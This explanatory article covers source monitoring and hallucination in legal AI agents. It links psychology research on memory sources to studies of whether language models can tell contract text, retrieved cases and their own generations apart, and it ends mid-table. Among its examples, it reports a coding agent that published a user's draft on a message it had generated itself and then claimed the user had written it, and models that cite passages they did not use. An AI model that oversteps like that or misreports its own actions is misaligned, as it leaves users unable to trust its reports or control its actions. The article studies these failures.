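# Source monitoring and hallucination in legal AI agents: telling contract text, retrieved authority, inference and generated completion apart

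## What are the four sources behind a legal assistant's answer?

A legal agent is a language model that carries out legal work in several steps, using tools such as search and document readers. Typical tasks are reviewing a contract, researching a point of law and drafting a memo. The finished document usually mixes material from four sources: the contract, court decisions the agent looked up, conclusions drawn from both, and text the model produced from its training alone. A lawyer who wants to rely on the document has to tell these apart, because each needs a different check. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for people's ability to tell where their own memories and beliefs came from. Failures of this ability resemble many of the mistakes legal agents make.

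### How the agent produces its text

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Further training then fits the model to particular uses. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone. This includes a good deal of law, since a model can often complete the wording of a well-known statute correctly. But the weights contain no documents that anyone could open to see where a phrase came from.

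When someone uses the model, it receives text and adds to it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The context window is the text available to the model while it does this. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the standard formula. Written out for a question X, a set of documents C and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, it is:

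p(answer | C, X) = p(y₁ | C, X) × p(y₂ | C, X, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, X, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token depends on the question, the documents and the answer so far. The model's weights determine how, so they affect every token, even in a word-for-word quotation. A reader can't tell from a token's probability whether the documents or the training influenced it more.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on questions such as the capitals of countries, with a statement in the context window that contradicted the memorised answer. Rephrasing the question could by itself change a model's reliance on the memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points. Giving a model a contract therefore does not guarantee that the model will base its answer on the contract's text.

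In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents that bear on the question and places them in the context window before the model answers. An agent can do this repeatedly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by a company that develops language models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, such as a search query, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adds planning and memory to the features that distinguish an agent from a bare model. It presents retrieval as a remedy for hallucination (plausible but false output), because the agent can base a conclusion on material in a legal database. The remedy is partial because the model still generates the conclusion from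 the same weights.

A research system for Chinese law, described in *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows the steps in practice. It searches a collection of 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases, and uses web search to fill gaps. A user types a question and may upload a document. A planning component splits the question into three to five subtasks. For each subtask, another component searches the collection, the web or the uploaded document, and the model summarizes the results. A last component merges the summaries and the source materials into a report.

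Software gives each source a tag, such as "statute 1" or "document 1", which appears as a link in the report. It also keeps a catalogue with the court, the case number and the original excerpt. The model chooses which tag follows which sentence and is instructed to cite only from the catalogue. A working link is therefore good evidence that the source exists and that the system retrieved it, but the model generates the claim that the sentence rests on that source.

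### The four sources

Contract text means words in the document the user gave the agent. Retrieved authority means a case, statute or rule whose text the agent fetched during the task. An inference is a claim that follows from identified passages in the contract text or retrieved authority. A faithful paraphrase also counts as an inference, because someone has to check that the new wording follows from the old. Generated completion is everything else, meaning content, true or false, that the model supplies from its training with no identified passage behind it.

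*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to attach a source sentence to each sentence of its answer and to label the relation as quotation, compression or inference. It has no label for content from training, and it leaves out an earlier scheme's "Other" category as rare and ill-defined. These omissions are reasonable for the paper's data, because experts had confirmed that the cited sentences fully supported every sentence of the reference answers. A legal memo comes with no such assurance, and content from training is what a lawyer most needs to see labelled.

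A statement is a generated completion if it has no source passage behind it, even if it is true. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) uses the example of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the United States Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which gives a party to an ordinary civil case 30 days to appeal. A model may well produce the rule number and the deadline correctly from its weights, but the answer is still a generated completion until the agent or a person looks the rule up. The lookup matters because the neighbouring provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, and a user who has just lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs needs that one. Whoever opens the rule has a fair chance of seeing the second provision, even if the model recalled only the first.

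Looking up a citation has to mean reading the source, because one part of a citation can be real and another false. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dealt with lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI to write court documents without checking the result. One document relied on a housing decision called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The reference number printed beside it belongs to a real case about a charity's liability for business rates, so a reader who checked only that the number was genuine would have missed the error. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, including the National Archives' database of judgments.

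The finished text doesn't show which of the four sources a statement came from, because the model writes them all by the same procedure and with the same fluency. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, a model can write text that fits the document entirely from parametric knowledge, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the document.

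Their experiments bear on this indirectly. They gave nine models Wikipedia passages, some old enough to count as training material and some written later, and tried to tell the two groups apart. Comparing the models' internal states with and without the passage worked fairly well, with scores from 0.71 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Adding measurements of the output improved the score by less than 0.01 on average. However, the later passages date from after February 2018, and the models are recent enough that many of these passages were probably in their training data too. The experiment also tests whether a passage was in the training data, not whether the model drew on it for a given answer. The blind spot is clear even without the experiment, because two identical sentences can come from different sources and nothing in their wording shows which source each came from.

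### An invented memo

The following example is invented, including its contract and its cases. It needs a few legal terms.

- The holding of a case is the court's ruling on an issue of law that the case raised, as Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law's *Holding* (1996) defines it. Remarks in passing and the parties' arguments are no part of it.
- A dissent is the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the court's decision, and it does not state the law.
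- A limiting clause is an exception, condition, cap or carve-out that narrows a contractual term.
- A pinpoint citation gives the exact page, paragraph or provision that a writer relies on. Taranukhin and Shwartz note that a document may exist while the provision cited from it does not.

A customer is in dispute with a supplier. Clause 12.2 of their contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees "except for breach of clause 9 (confidentiality)". The agent has the contract in its context window and has retrieved one decision, Case A, in which a court enforced a similar cap between two businesses. It writes a memo with five key sentences.

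| Sentence in the memo | True source |
|---|---|
| "The Supplier's liability is limited to twelve months' fees, except for breach of clause 9 (confidentiality)." | Contract text, copied from clause 12.2 |
| "A cap on liability agreed between businesses is enforceable." | Retrieved authority, copied from Case A |
| "A claim for late delivery is therefore capped at twelve months' fees." | Inference from clause 12.2 and Case A |
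| "Under Case B, the cap applies even if the breach was deliberate." | Generated completion; there is no Case B |
| "The cap covers all claims against the Supplier." | Generated completion; clause 12.2 leaves confidentiality claims uncapped |

The five sentences take different amounts of work to check, though they look equally well founded on the page. For the clause, the lawyer compares the memo with the contract. For Case A, the lawyer reads the decision to confirm that the words are there and belong to the holding, not a dissent. For the late-delivery sentence, the lawyer has to work through an argument: late delivery does not breach clause 9, so the exception does not apply and the cap does. That argument also assumes that no other clause lifts the cap for late delivery, which the lawyer can confirm only by reading the rest of the contract. For Case B, the lawyer searches for the decision,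 finds nothing to compare the sentence with, and strikes it out.

The sentence about "all claims" is the hardest to label. It reads like a summary of clause 12.2, and the model may well have started from that clause. But the clause does not contain those words, and the claim does not follow from it, so the sentence is neither contract text nor an inference. The word "all" goes beyond the contract, and no passage supports it.

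Classifying by type of error would separate the two generated completions. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test set for legal agents, distinguishes 27 types of error. Case B would count as source fabrication, and the sentence about all claims as exception omission. Both classifications are useful, but the four sources also apply to sentences with no errors, because they describe where a sentence came from rather than what is wrong with it.

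### Support and use

A passage supports a claim if the claim follows from it. The model used the passage if the passage caused it to make the claim. In a careful human memo, a passage that meets one of these conditions usually meets the other, but in a model's memo it may meet only one, as in the sentence from Case A.

The table assumes that the model copied the sentence from Case A. But the enforceability of caps between businesses is a familiar point of commercial law that appears many times in a model's training data. The model could have generated the same sentence from its weights, then attached Case A because it was in the context window and matched. The memo would be identical, and Case A would support the sentence just as well, but the sentence would have begun as a generated completion and Case A would have had no part in producing it.

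The distinction has appeared under several names. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports the output, and contributive if it is training material that influenced the model to produce it. They point out that the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the idea to documents in the context window. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and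 then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

There is evidence that models attach citations this way. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a small open model answer questions from five numbered passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

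Between 9 and 15 per cent of citations moved to the altered passage on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The experiment shows only that overlapping words can lead a model to cite a different passage from the one that supports the claim. It does not show where the answer itself came from, and larger models may behave differently.

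One way to test whether the model used Case A is to remove it from the context window and run the task again. If the sentence about enforceable caps disappears, the model probably relied on Case A to some extent. If the sentence stays, the result is ambiguous, because the model might still have relied on Case A when it was there. Trinh and colleagues examined four methods built on this kind of comparison and found them unreliable when the model already has the same knowledge in its weights. A passage may then score near zero either because it is irrelevant or because the model could have answered without it.

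A lawyer deciding whether to send this memo mainly needs to know that Case A supports it, and can check by reading the case, regardless of how the model produced the answer. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next hundred contracts has more reason to care whether it actually used its sources. An agent that writes from memory and finds its authorities afterwards will do well when the usual rule applies, but badly when a contract or a recent decision departs from it.

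A model can also use a source and still write something the source contradicts. This would be the case if the model started from clause 12.2 when it wrote that the cap covers all claims. A log could accurately show that the agent had opened the contract at the right page even though the sentence was wrong.

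## How do people judge where a memory came from?

People remember events they saw, things they read and things they only imagined, and most of the time they can tell which is which. In the 1970s, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye began to study how people do this. Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that the work grew out of a worry about what keeps people from making everything up if they construct their memories.

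In an early experiment, people confused their own thoughts with outside events. Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977), in *Fact and fantasy*, varied how often they showed people each item and how often they tested them on it. Each test required people to produce the item from memory. Extra tests on an item made people later overestimate how often they had seen it, so they had partly counted their own recollections as presentations.

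### Inferring a source from features

In *Reality Monitoring* (1981), Johnson and Raye proposed that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because it has no label stating where it came from. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of mental effort, such as searching for an answer or building an image. These differences hold only on average, so people can mistake a vivid daydream for something they saw.

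Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a wider account, the source monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring* and applied it to eyewitness testimony, unconscious plagiarism and fiction that people come to believe. *Monitoring what is real*, a later experimental paper, lists the features people can draw on, including meaning and emotion. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio, not television. They may reach this conclusion by weighing the features together or by comparing the memory with earlier ones.

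Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or produced themselves. People also have to tell one outside source from another. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of a witness who must decide whether they saw the defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had pairs of students produce words in conversation while others listened. Telling one's own words from a partner's was easier than telling two other people's words apart. The framework predicts this because only a person's own words carry traces of the effort of producing them.

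People make an externalising error when they report something they generated themselves as having come from outside, and an internalising error when they take something from outside for their own idea. In *Monitoring what is real*, healthy participants made more externalising than internalising errors, whether they had seen or heard the material and whether they had responded to it in thought or in speech. A legal agent that presents an invented case as real makes an error that looks like externalising, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that a similar process produced it.

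Several experiments support the idea that people use mental effort and sensory detail as cues to a memory's source. Johnson, Kahan and Raye (1984) found that people had more trouble identifying the source of their real dreams than of dreams they had made up while awake, presumably because making up a dream takes deliberate effort. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) asked people to imagine words in either their own voice or another speaker's. Those who used their own voice were better at picking out the words the speaker had really said.

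Judging a source also takes longer than recognising an item. Johnson, Kounios and Reeder (1994) had people answer at set moments after a word appeared. People could recognise an item sooner than they could tell whether they had seen or imagined it. This is consistent with source judgements needing more information than recognition does, or a different kind of information.

### Quick judgements and slower checks

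Most source judgements are quick. A person remembers a voice or a place, and the source seems obvious without deliberate thought. Psychologists call this heuristic judgement. Systematic judgement is a slower, deliberate search for evidence. *Memory of Fictional Information* gives the example of someone who remembers the armchair where they read a novel and works out from this that a piece of information came from the novel.

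Quick judgements about a memory's source rely on the features in the memory, so they are less accurate when the person was distracted as the memory formed. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, distraction harms memory for the source more than memory for the item. So a distracted reader may remember a fact but forget where it came from. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* identifies similar sources, repeated events and long delays as other causes of confusion.

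Slow checking takes time and attention, so people often skip it when they are tired or in a hurry. It also fails when someone applies a bad rule, such as treating a lack of visual detail as proof that an event never happened.

People can judge where a memory came from by plausibility alone. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how people may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This works well unless the newspaper prints something readers wouldn't expect, in which case it misleads them.

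Familiarity is another misleading cue. People process something more easily the second time they encounter it, and psychologists call this ease fluency. Fluency makes a thing feel familiar, but that feeling doesn't show where they encountered it before. Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko tested how this affects judgments of fame in *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989). Participants read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and learned that none belonged to famous people. They then judged the fame of names from that list, mixed with new obscure names and the names of somewhat famous people.

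Immediately after reading the first list, participants rarely mistook Weisdorf for someone famous, because they remembered where they had seen the name. A day later, they were more likely to call an obscure name famous if it had been on that list than if it was new. Anyone who remembered seeing a name on the list could be sure it wasn't famous, so the errors came from participants finding a name familiar but forgetting where they had seen it.

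People also report words they were never given. Roediger and McDermott (1995) gave participants lists of words related to "sleep", such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", but left out "sleep" itself. Participants recalled the missing word for 40 per cent of the lists in one experiment and 55 per cent in another. They may have thought of "sleep" while hearing the list and later mistaken the thought for a word they had heard, which would be an externalising error. They may also have remembered the general meaning of the list and filled in the word when they tried to recall it.

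In unconscious plagiarism, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of four people take turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own answers and to add new ones that nobody had given. About 3 to 9 per cent of answers had come from someone else, despite instructions to avoid this. The most common source was the person who had spoken just before the participant, when the participant was probably thinking of their own next answer.

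The two parts of that experiment measure different errors. Someone who claims another person's answer as their own has remembered the answer but got its source wrong, while someone who offers an old answer as new may have failed to recognise it at all.

### Confabulation and its rival explanations

Some of the most severe failures occur in patients with brain damage who confabulate, meaning that they make false statements without intending to deceive and without knowing that the statements are false. Confabulation can follow damage to the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, often from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). It also occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a severe lack of vitamin B1. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman in hospital who insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby. Her child was over thirty by then,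 so her memory of having a baby to feed was real but decades old.

A source monitoring account attributes confabulation to a failure to check where a memory came from. The patient mistakes something imagined, or pieces of several old memories, for a memory of a recent event. Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor (1997) compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate. All of them were poor at identifying sources, so poor source memory can't be enough to cause confabulation, although it may contribute when other problems are present.

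Schnider attributes confabulation to confusion about time. In a test he and his colleagues published in 1996, patients looked at a long run of pictures and pointed out any that repeated. They then saw the same pictures in a new order and had to point out only the repeats within the second run. Confabulating patients did about as well on the first run as other patients with memory loss, but in the second they wrongly picked out many pictures they had previously seen only in the first.

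Their recognition was working, but they couldn't tell whether a memory belonged to the present task. This could count as a source error, since time is one of the features in Johnson's framework. Schnider disagrees with the framework about the mechanism, arguing that a healthy brain suppresses irrelevant memories before the person becomes aware of them, and so before the person can judge their source.

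Other researchers, including Burgess and Shallice (1996), attribute confabulation to faulty retrieval: the patient searches memory with a poor description of the target, brings up the wrong material and fails to reject it. Moscovitch and Melo (1997) asked patients to describe events from their own lives and from history, and those who confabulated gave false accounts of both. A false account of something that happened before the patient was born is hard to explain as a misdated personal memory, which counts against temporal confusion as a complete explanation. The retrieval account still overlaps with source monitoring, because it also includes a checking step.

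Studies of patients who hallucinate test externalising errors more directly. (In medicine, a hallucination is a perception with no outside cause, rather than a false output from a language model.) Bentall, Baker and Havers (1991), in *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations*, compared these patients with patients who had delusions but had never hallucinated, and with healthy people. Participants worked out answers to easy and difficult clues and listened to other word pairs. A week later, they had to say where the words had come from. The hallucinating patients were more likely to credit the experimenter with answers they had worked hard to produce themselves. The effort should have been a good sign that the answers were their own, so the result suggests that these patients made poor use of it.

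### Misled eyewitnesses

Source confusion may also explain why witnesses report things they only heard about afterwards. In 1975, Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them a question that mentioned a barn, although the film contained none. A week later, these people were more likely than the others to say they had seen a barn. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Loftus at first thought the new information overwrote the old memory. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) proposed that witnesses may remember the suggestion and mistake it for something they saw.

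*And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes an earlier experiment and repeats it with a longer delay. Participants in the original experiment saw a slide of four people in a cluttered office and then read a description of about 400 words. Half read an accurate description, and half read one that also mentioned eight objects that were not in the picture. The memory test listed 32 objects, eight from each of four groups: in the picture only, in the picture and the description, in the misleading description only, and in neither.

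Half the participants took a yes/no test on whether each object was in the picture. The others took a source test, choosing between "picture", "text", "both" and "neither". Misled participants wrongly said on the yes/no test that suggested objects were in the picture, but Lindsay and Johnson found no misinformation effect on the source test. The results were the same in a second experiment, which changed the yes/no question to whether people remembered seeing the object and removed wording from the source test that might have served as a warning.

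Nuest showed participants the picture, gave them the description a week later, and tested them immediately afterward. The analysis included only the 99 of 186 students who had especially strong or weak mental imagery. On the yes/no test, participants wrongly placed an average of 2.10 of the eight suggested objects in the picture, compared with 1.16 on the source test. They also correctly placed fewer of the picture-only objects in the picture, 2.24 compared with 3.48 on the source test.

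In Nuest's study, asking about the source was followed by fewer wrong answers among misled participants, but also among those who had read the accurate description and had never come across the suggested objects. In the strong-imagery group, for example, wrong answers among these accurately informed participants fell from 1.91 to 0.83. Better memory for what was in the misleading text can't explain an improvement among people who hadn't read it. The source test also didn't help misled readers significantly more than the others. These results support a weaker claim than Nuest's conclusion that asking about the source had prevented the misinformation effect.

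The scoring also makes the two tests hard to compare. On the source test, Nuest describes giving a point for answers marked "picture". If "both" earned no point, a misled participant who thought an object was in both the picture and the text would not have been counted as wrong.

Lindsay and Johnson had noticed a similar general fall in "picture" answers. They attributed this to people applying a stricter standard when asked about sources, which leads them to reject some true memories as well as some false ones. To tell whether people have become better judges or only more cautious, researchers need to measure accuracy and caution separately.

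### Measuring discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory provides such a measure. It treats each memory as giving some amount of evidence for an external source. External items give more evidence on average than internal ones, but the amounts overlap. A person answers "external" when the evidence passes a threshold called the response criterion. That answer is a hit if the item was external and a false alarm, or externalising error, if it was internal.

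The standard measure of discrimination is:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If both groups of items have normal distributions with the same spread, d' is the distance between their averages. A d' of zero means the person can't tell the sources apart.

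A common measure of the criterion is:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means the person is reluctant to answer "external", and a negative c means they give that answer readily. Three invented people, each judging 100 external and 100 internal items, show why the percentage of correct answers isn't enough.

| Person | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d' | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
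| Ann | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Cara | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.1 | +1.0 |

Ann, Ben and Cara can tell the sources apart about equally well, although Ann gets more answers right. Ben and Cara have the same percentage correct, but Ben attributes half of his own ideas to an outside source, while Cara does this with almost none of hers. Ben's account of what he had read would therefore be much less reliable than Cara's.

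The percentage correct also depends on the mix of items. If 90 per cent of the items were external, Ben would score 93 per cent and Cara 55 per cent, even though neither had changed how they judge. Someone who answered "external" every time would score 90 per cent without being able to tell the sources apart.

Nuest's averages give an example with real people. Both sources in that experiment were external, so "in the picture" replaces "external" as the signal. Dividing the averages by eight gives a hit rate of 0.435 and a false alarm rate of 0.26 on the yes/no test, and 0.28 and 0.145 on the source test. d' is about 0.47 on both tests, while c rises from 0.40 on the yes/no test to 0.82 on the source test. For misled readers alone, d' rises only from about 0.27 to 0.36 when the strong and weak imagery groups are given equal weight. These calculations are crude because they use group averages,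 and the problem with "both" answers remains, but most of the change looks like greater caution.

A hit rate of 100 per cent or a false alarm rate of zero makes z infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items before calculating the rates used in d'. A single d' compares only two categories. HED's *source memory*, an entry in a catalogue of psychological tasks, includes tests with three or more sources, which researchers can use to see which source people mistake for which.

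### Remembering an item and remembering its source

A person can recognise a sentence and have no idea where it came from, and then guess. Multinomial models estimate how often this happens. They describe an answer as the end of a branching path, with a probability at each branch. In a simplified version, D is the probability that a person recognises an item, s the probability that they then remember its source, and g the probability that they guess "external" when they don't. Leaving out guesses about items the person fails to recognise:

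- For an external item, the probability of answering "external" is D × s + D × (1 − s) × g.
- For an internal item, it is D × (1 − s) × g.

Suppose D is 0.8 and s is 0.5. A person who guesses "external" 70 per cent of the time gives that answer for 68 per cent of external items and 28 per cent of internal ones. If the person guesses "external" 30 per cent of the time, the figures fall to 52 and 12 per cent. The difference between external and internal items stays at 40 percentage points, which is D × s, because the person remembers as many items and sources as before.

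A full model also covers guesses about unrecognised items, so the test includes new items to measure how often people claim to recognise something they have never encountered. Researchers then look for the probabilities that best reproduce the number of answers of each kind. The data usually can't determine every probability, so researchers have to assume that some are equal, for instance that people recognise external and internal items equally often.

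*Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reviews work by Bayen and colleagues, who separated memory from guessing and found that expectations seem to affect guesses about a source more than memory for it. People who have forgotten a source also tend to guess in proportion to how often each source came up earlier. Someone who has read mostly genuine quotations may therefore label a passage a quotation without remembering where it came from.

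These models usually treat remembering as all or nothing, whereas signal detection theory allows for degrees of evidence. Neither assumption is obviously right. A witness may remember that a woman made a remark but not which woman, and an all-or-nothing model cannot easily represent that partial memory.

The standard test of source memory shows each item without its source, so a wrong answer could mean that the person never stored the source or that they could not retrieve it. *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (Symeonidou and Kuhlmann, 2021) introduces a test that shows the source again with the item, to help people retrieve whatever they had stored.

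## Can a language model tell where its own words came from?

Researchers can give language models much the same source memory tests that psychologists give people. Some experiments test whether a model can tell its own words from a user's. Others test whether it can tell if an answer came from a document or from its own weights. Lawyers mostly need a legal agent to have the second ability, because the main danger is that a generated completion is mistaken for contract text or retrieved authority.

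### Supplied words and self-generated words

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a word-pair test from research on people. The model receives either a pair of related words or one word and a blank. It must copy the second word or, if there is a blank, make one up. It must then label the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The paper tests six open models, none of them close to the strongest models of 2026: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

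The experiments varied how soon the model had to judge the source. In the first arrangement, the model completed a pair and judged the source in a single reply. In the second, it did both over four turns of a conversation. In the third, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the test, then saw only the first word of each pair and had to give the source of the second word. In half of these longer conversations, it also got feedback after every answer.

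In the first two arrangements, all six models correctly identified all their own words, but their results for the words the user supplied varied. In the four-turn version, Llama 3.3 identified all of the user's words, while one of the smaller Gemma models identified only 48 per cent and labelled the rest as its own.

The delay reversed this pattern. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76 per cent of supplied words but only 38 per cent of self-generated ones. They attributed most of the words they had generated to the user, and these answers look like externalising errors. One Gemma model labelled all of its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations.

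The percentages suggest that the models were good at recognising supplied words, but signal detection theory gives a different picture. The paper treats "internal" as the signal, whereas the examples of Ann, Ben and Cara used "external". A hit is now a self-generated word that the model called internal, and a false alarm is a supplied word that it called internal. The averages without feedback give a hit rate of 0.385 and a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.763 = 0.237, so:

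d' = z(0.385) − z(0.237) = −0.292 − (−0.716) ≈ 0.42

c = −½ × [−0.292 + (−0.716)] ≈ 0.50

The positive c means the models were biased against answering "internal". If "external" were the signal instead, d' would stay at 0.42 and c would become −0.50.

Pooling the models hides large differences between them. Ranjan and colleagues calculated d' for each conversation separately, and without feedback most models averaged close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, averaging 2.0 for ten pairs and 1.6 for twenty. A score of 2.0 is a good result because, with only five words from each source, the usual correction for perfect scores limits d' to about 2.8.

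The d' values show that most of the models could hardly tell the two sources apart. They scored higher on supplied words because they answered "external" more often. These results count against the paper's interpretation of the higher scores as support for Johnson and Raye's theory that outside events leave richer detail in memory than imagined ones.

These poor results are surprising because the earlier conversation was still part of the models' input. A model only had to find the right turn and check whether it contained a word or a blank. A software setting may partly explain the results. The researchers left the maximum context length at its default, and a low limit would have cut off the earliest pairs. Llama 3.3 did so well that this is unlikely to have happened to it often.

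Some errors began before the model judged any source. The paper uses the term "reading hallucination" for cases where the model writes a different word from the one the user supplied. The question of where the word came from then has no clear answer, because the user supplied a word, but not the one the model wrote.

One of the smaller Gemma models miscopied 63 per cent of supplied words when it did the whole task in a single reply, but it gave the right source for every word it copied correctly. Spreading the task over four turns cut its copying errors to 10 per cent, but it then gave the right source for only 54 per cent of the words it copied correctly. Copying and judging the source can therefore fail separately. A legal agent might likewise quote a clause perfectly but name the wrong contract, or the reverse.

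The models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy after the delay. In the short arrangements, they tended to be more confident when they were right, but in the longer conversations, their average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

Feedback didn't fix this. With ten pairs, it raised Llama 3.3's d' from 2.0 to 2.3, but the model's confidence became worse than chance at predicting which answers were right (0.34, where chance is 0.5). This was partly because the model was more confident about one source than the other. Among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without. Feedback gave one of the smaller Gemma models a d' of −0.95, which means the model tended to swap the two labels, so its answers must still have depended on the source.

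### Recognising its own messages

Chat software labels each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model itself) or the system, which supplies standing instructions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same short text in each of the three roles and compared the resulting internal states within each of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the states for the assistant role were clearly distinct from those for the other two roles.

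When the researchers asked, seven of those 13 models could also say that they had written the message, and none of the other 12 could. If the internal mark and the ability to answer were unrelated, a split like this would have a probability of 0.004.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the models. When they replaced a few components of the internal state with those from the user version of the same text, the models almost never claimed to have written the message. The reverse edit made models claim to have written the user's messages, though the strength of this effect varied widely. The edits also changed how several models played a guessing game in which their role depended on who had written an earlier message, even though they were never asked about authorship during the game.

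The test texts were the same for every model, so the models were recognising a label rather than their own writing. Small formatting details could matter a great deal. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing an empty block that normally precedes the assistant's text cut the rate at which the model claimed the message as its own from 79 to 10 per cent. A legal agent might therefore mistake its own notes for outside text if the software saved them to a file and loaded them back as a document.

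In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes Anthropic's coding agent attributing its own message to the user during ordinary work. Dwyer had asked the agent for the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent found five, then generated a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish the draft, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

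In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this fault is distinct from hallucination. The agent's reply looks like an externalising error, but the cause is uncertain. The surrounding software may have stored the agent's message under the user's label, in which case the model read the label correctly and still gave the wrong answer. If the label was right, the model made the mistake.

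Recognising text without a label is harder. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that models had some ability to recognise their own writing, another found no consistent ability, and a third found that the ability varied between models. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. When asked only whether a text was their own, most scored below 90 per cent, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own. Most of the models rarely answered "yes".

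Stronger commercial models do somewhat better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) inserted text into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions that went against its usual preferences, and it never labelled one of its own messages as inserted. This very strict criterion resembles Cara's, with few false alarms and many misses.

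Stronger prompting raised its detection of one type of insertion to 95 per cent, but warning models in advance also made them deny writing more of their own messages. The models rarely mentioned an insertion unless asked. Their answers often depended on superficial cues such as writing style and stray formatting marks. Some models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

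A model can also react to its own writing without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain of the next token when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. A version of one model from before its chat training showed no such difference.

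Answering a direct question about authorship seems to use a different process. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". The model could report that someone had started the answer for it. The researchers then replaced its stored state for the user's question with the state from a request to describe haggis, and the model no longer reported any interference. The edit worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compared a stored intention with the text only when it had to report. The edit did not work through the internal signals that the researchers had linked to the model's certainty.

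### Did the answer come from the document?

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied the boundary that matters most for a legal agent. They gave a model a one-sentence document and a factual question, let it answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The reply is a source report, a model's own statement of where its answer came from. They tested four open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the conditions looked like this:

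| Document | Model's answer | Source report |
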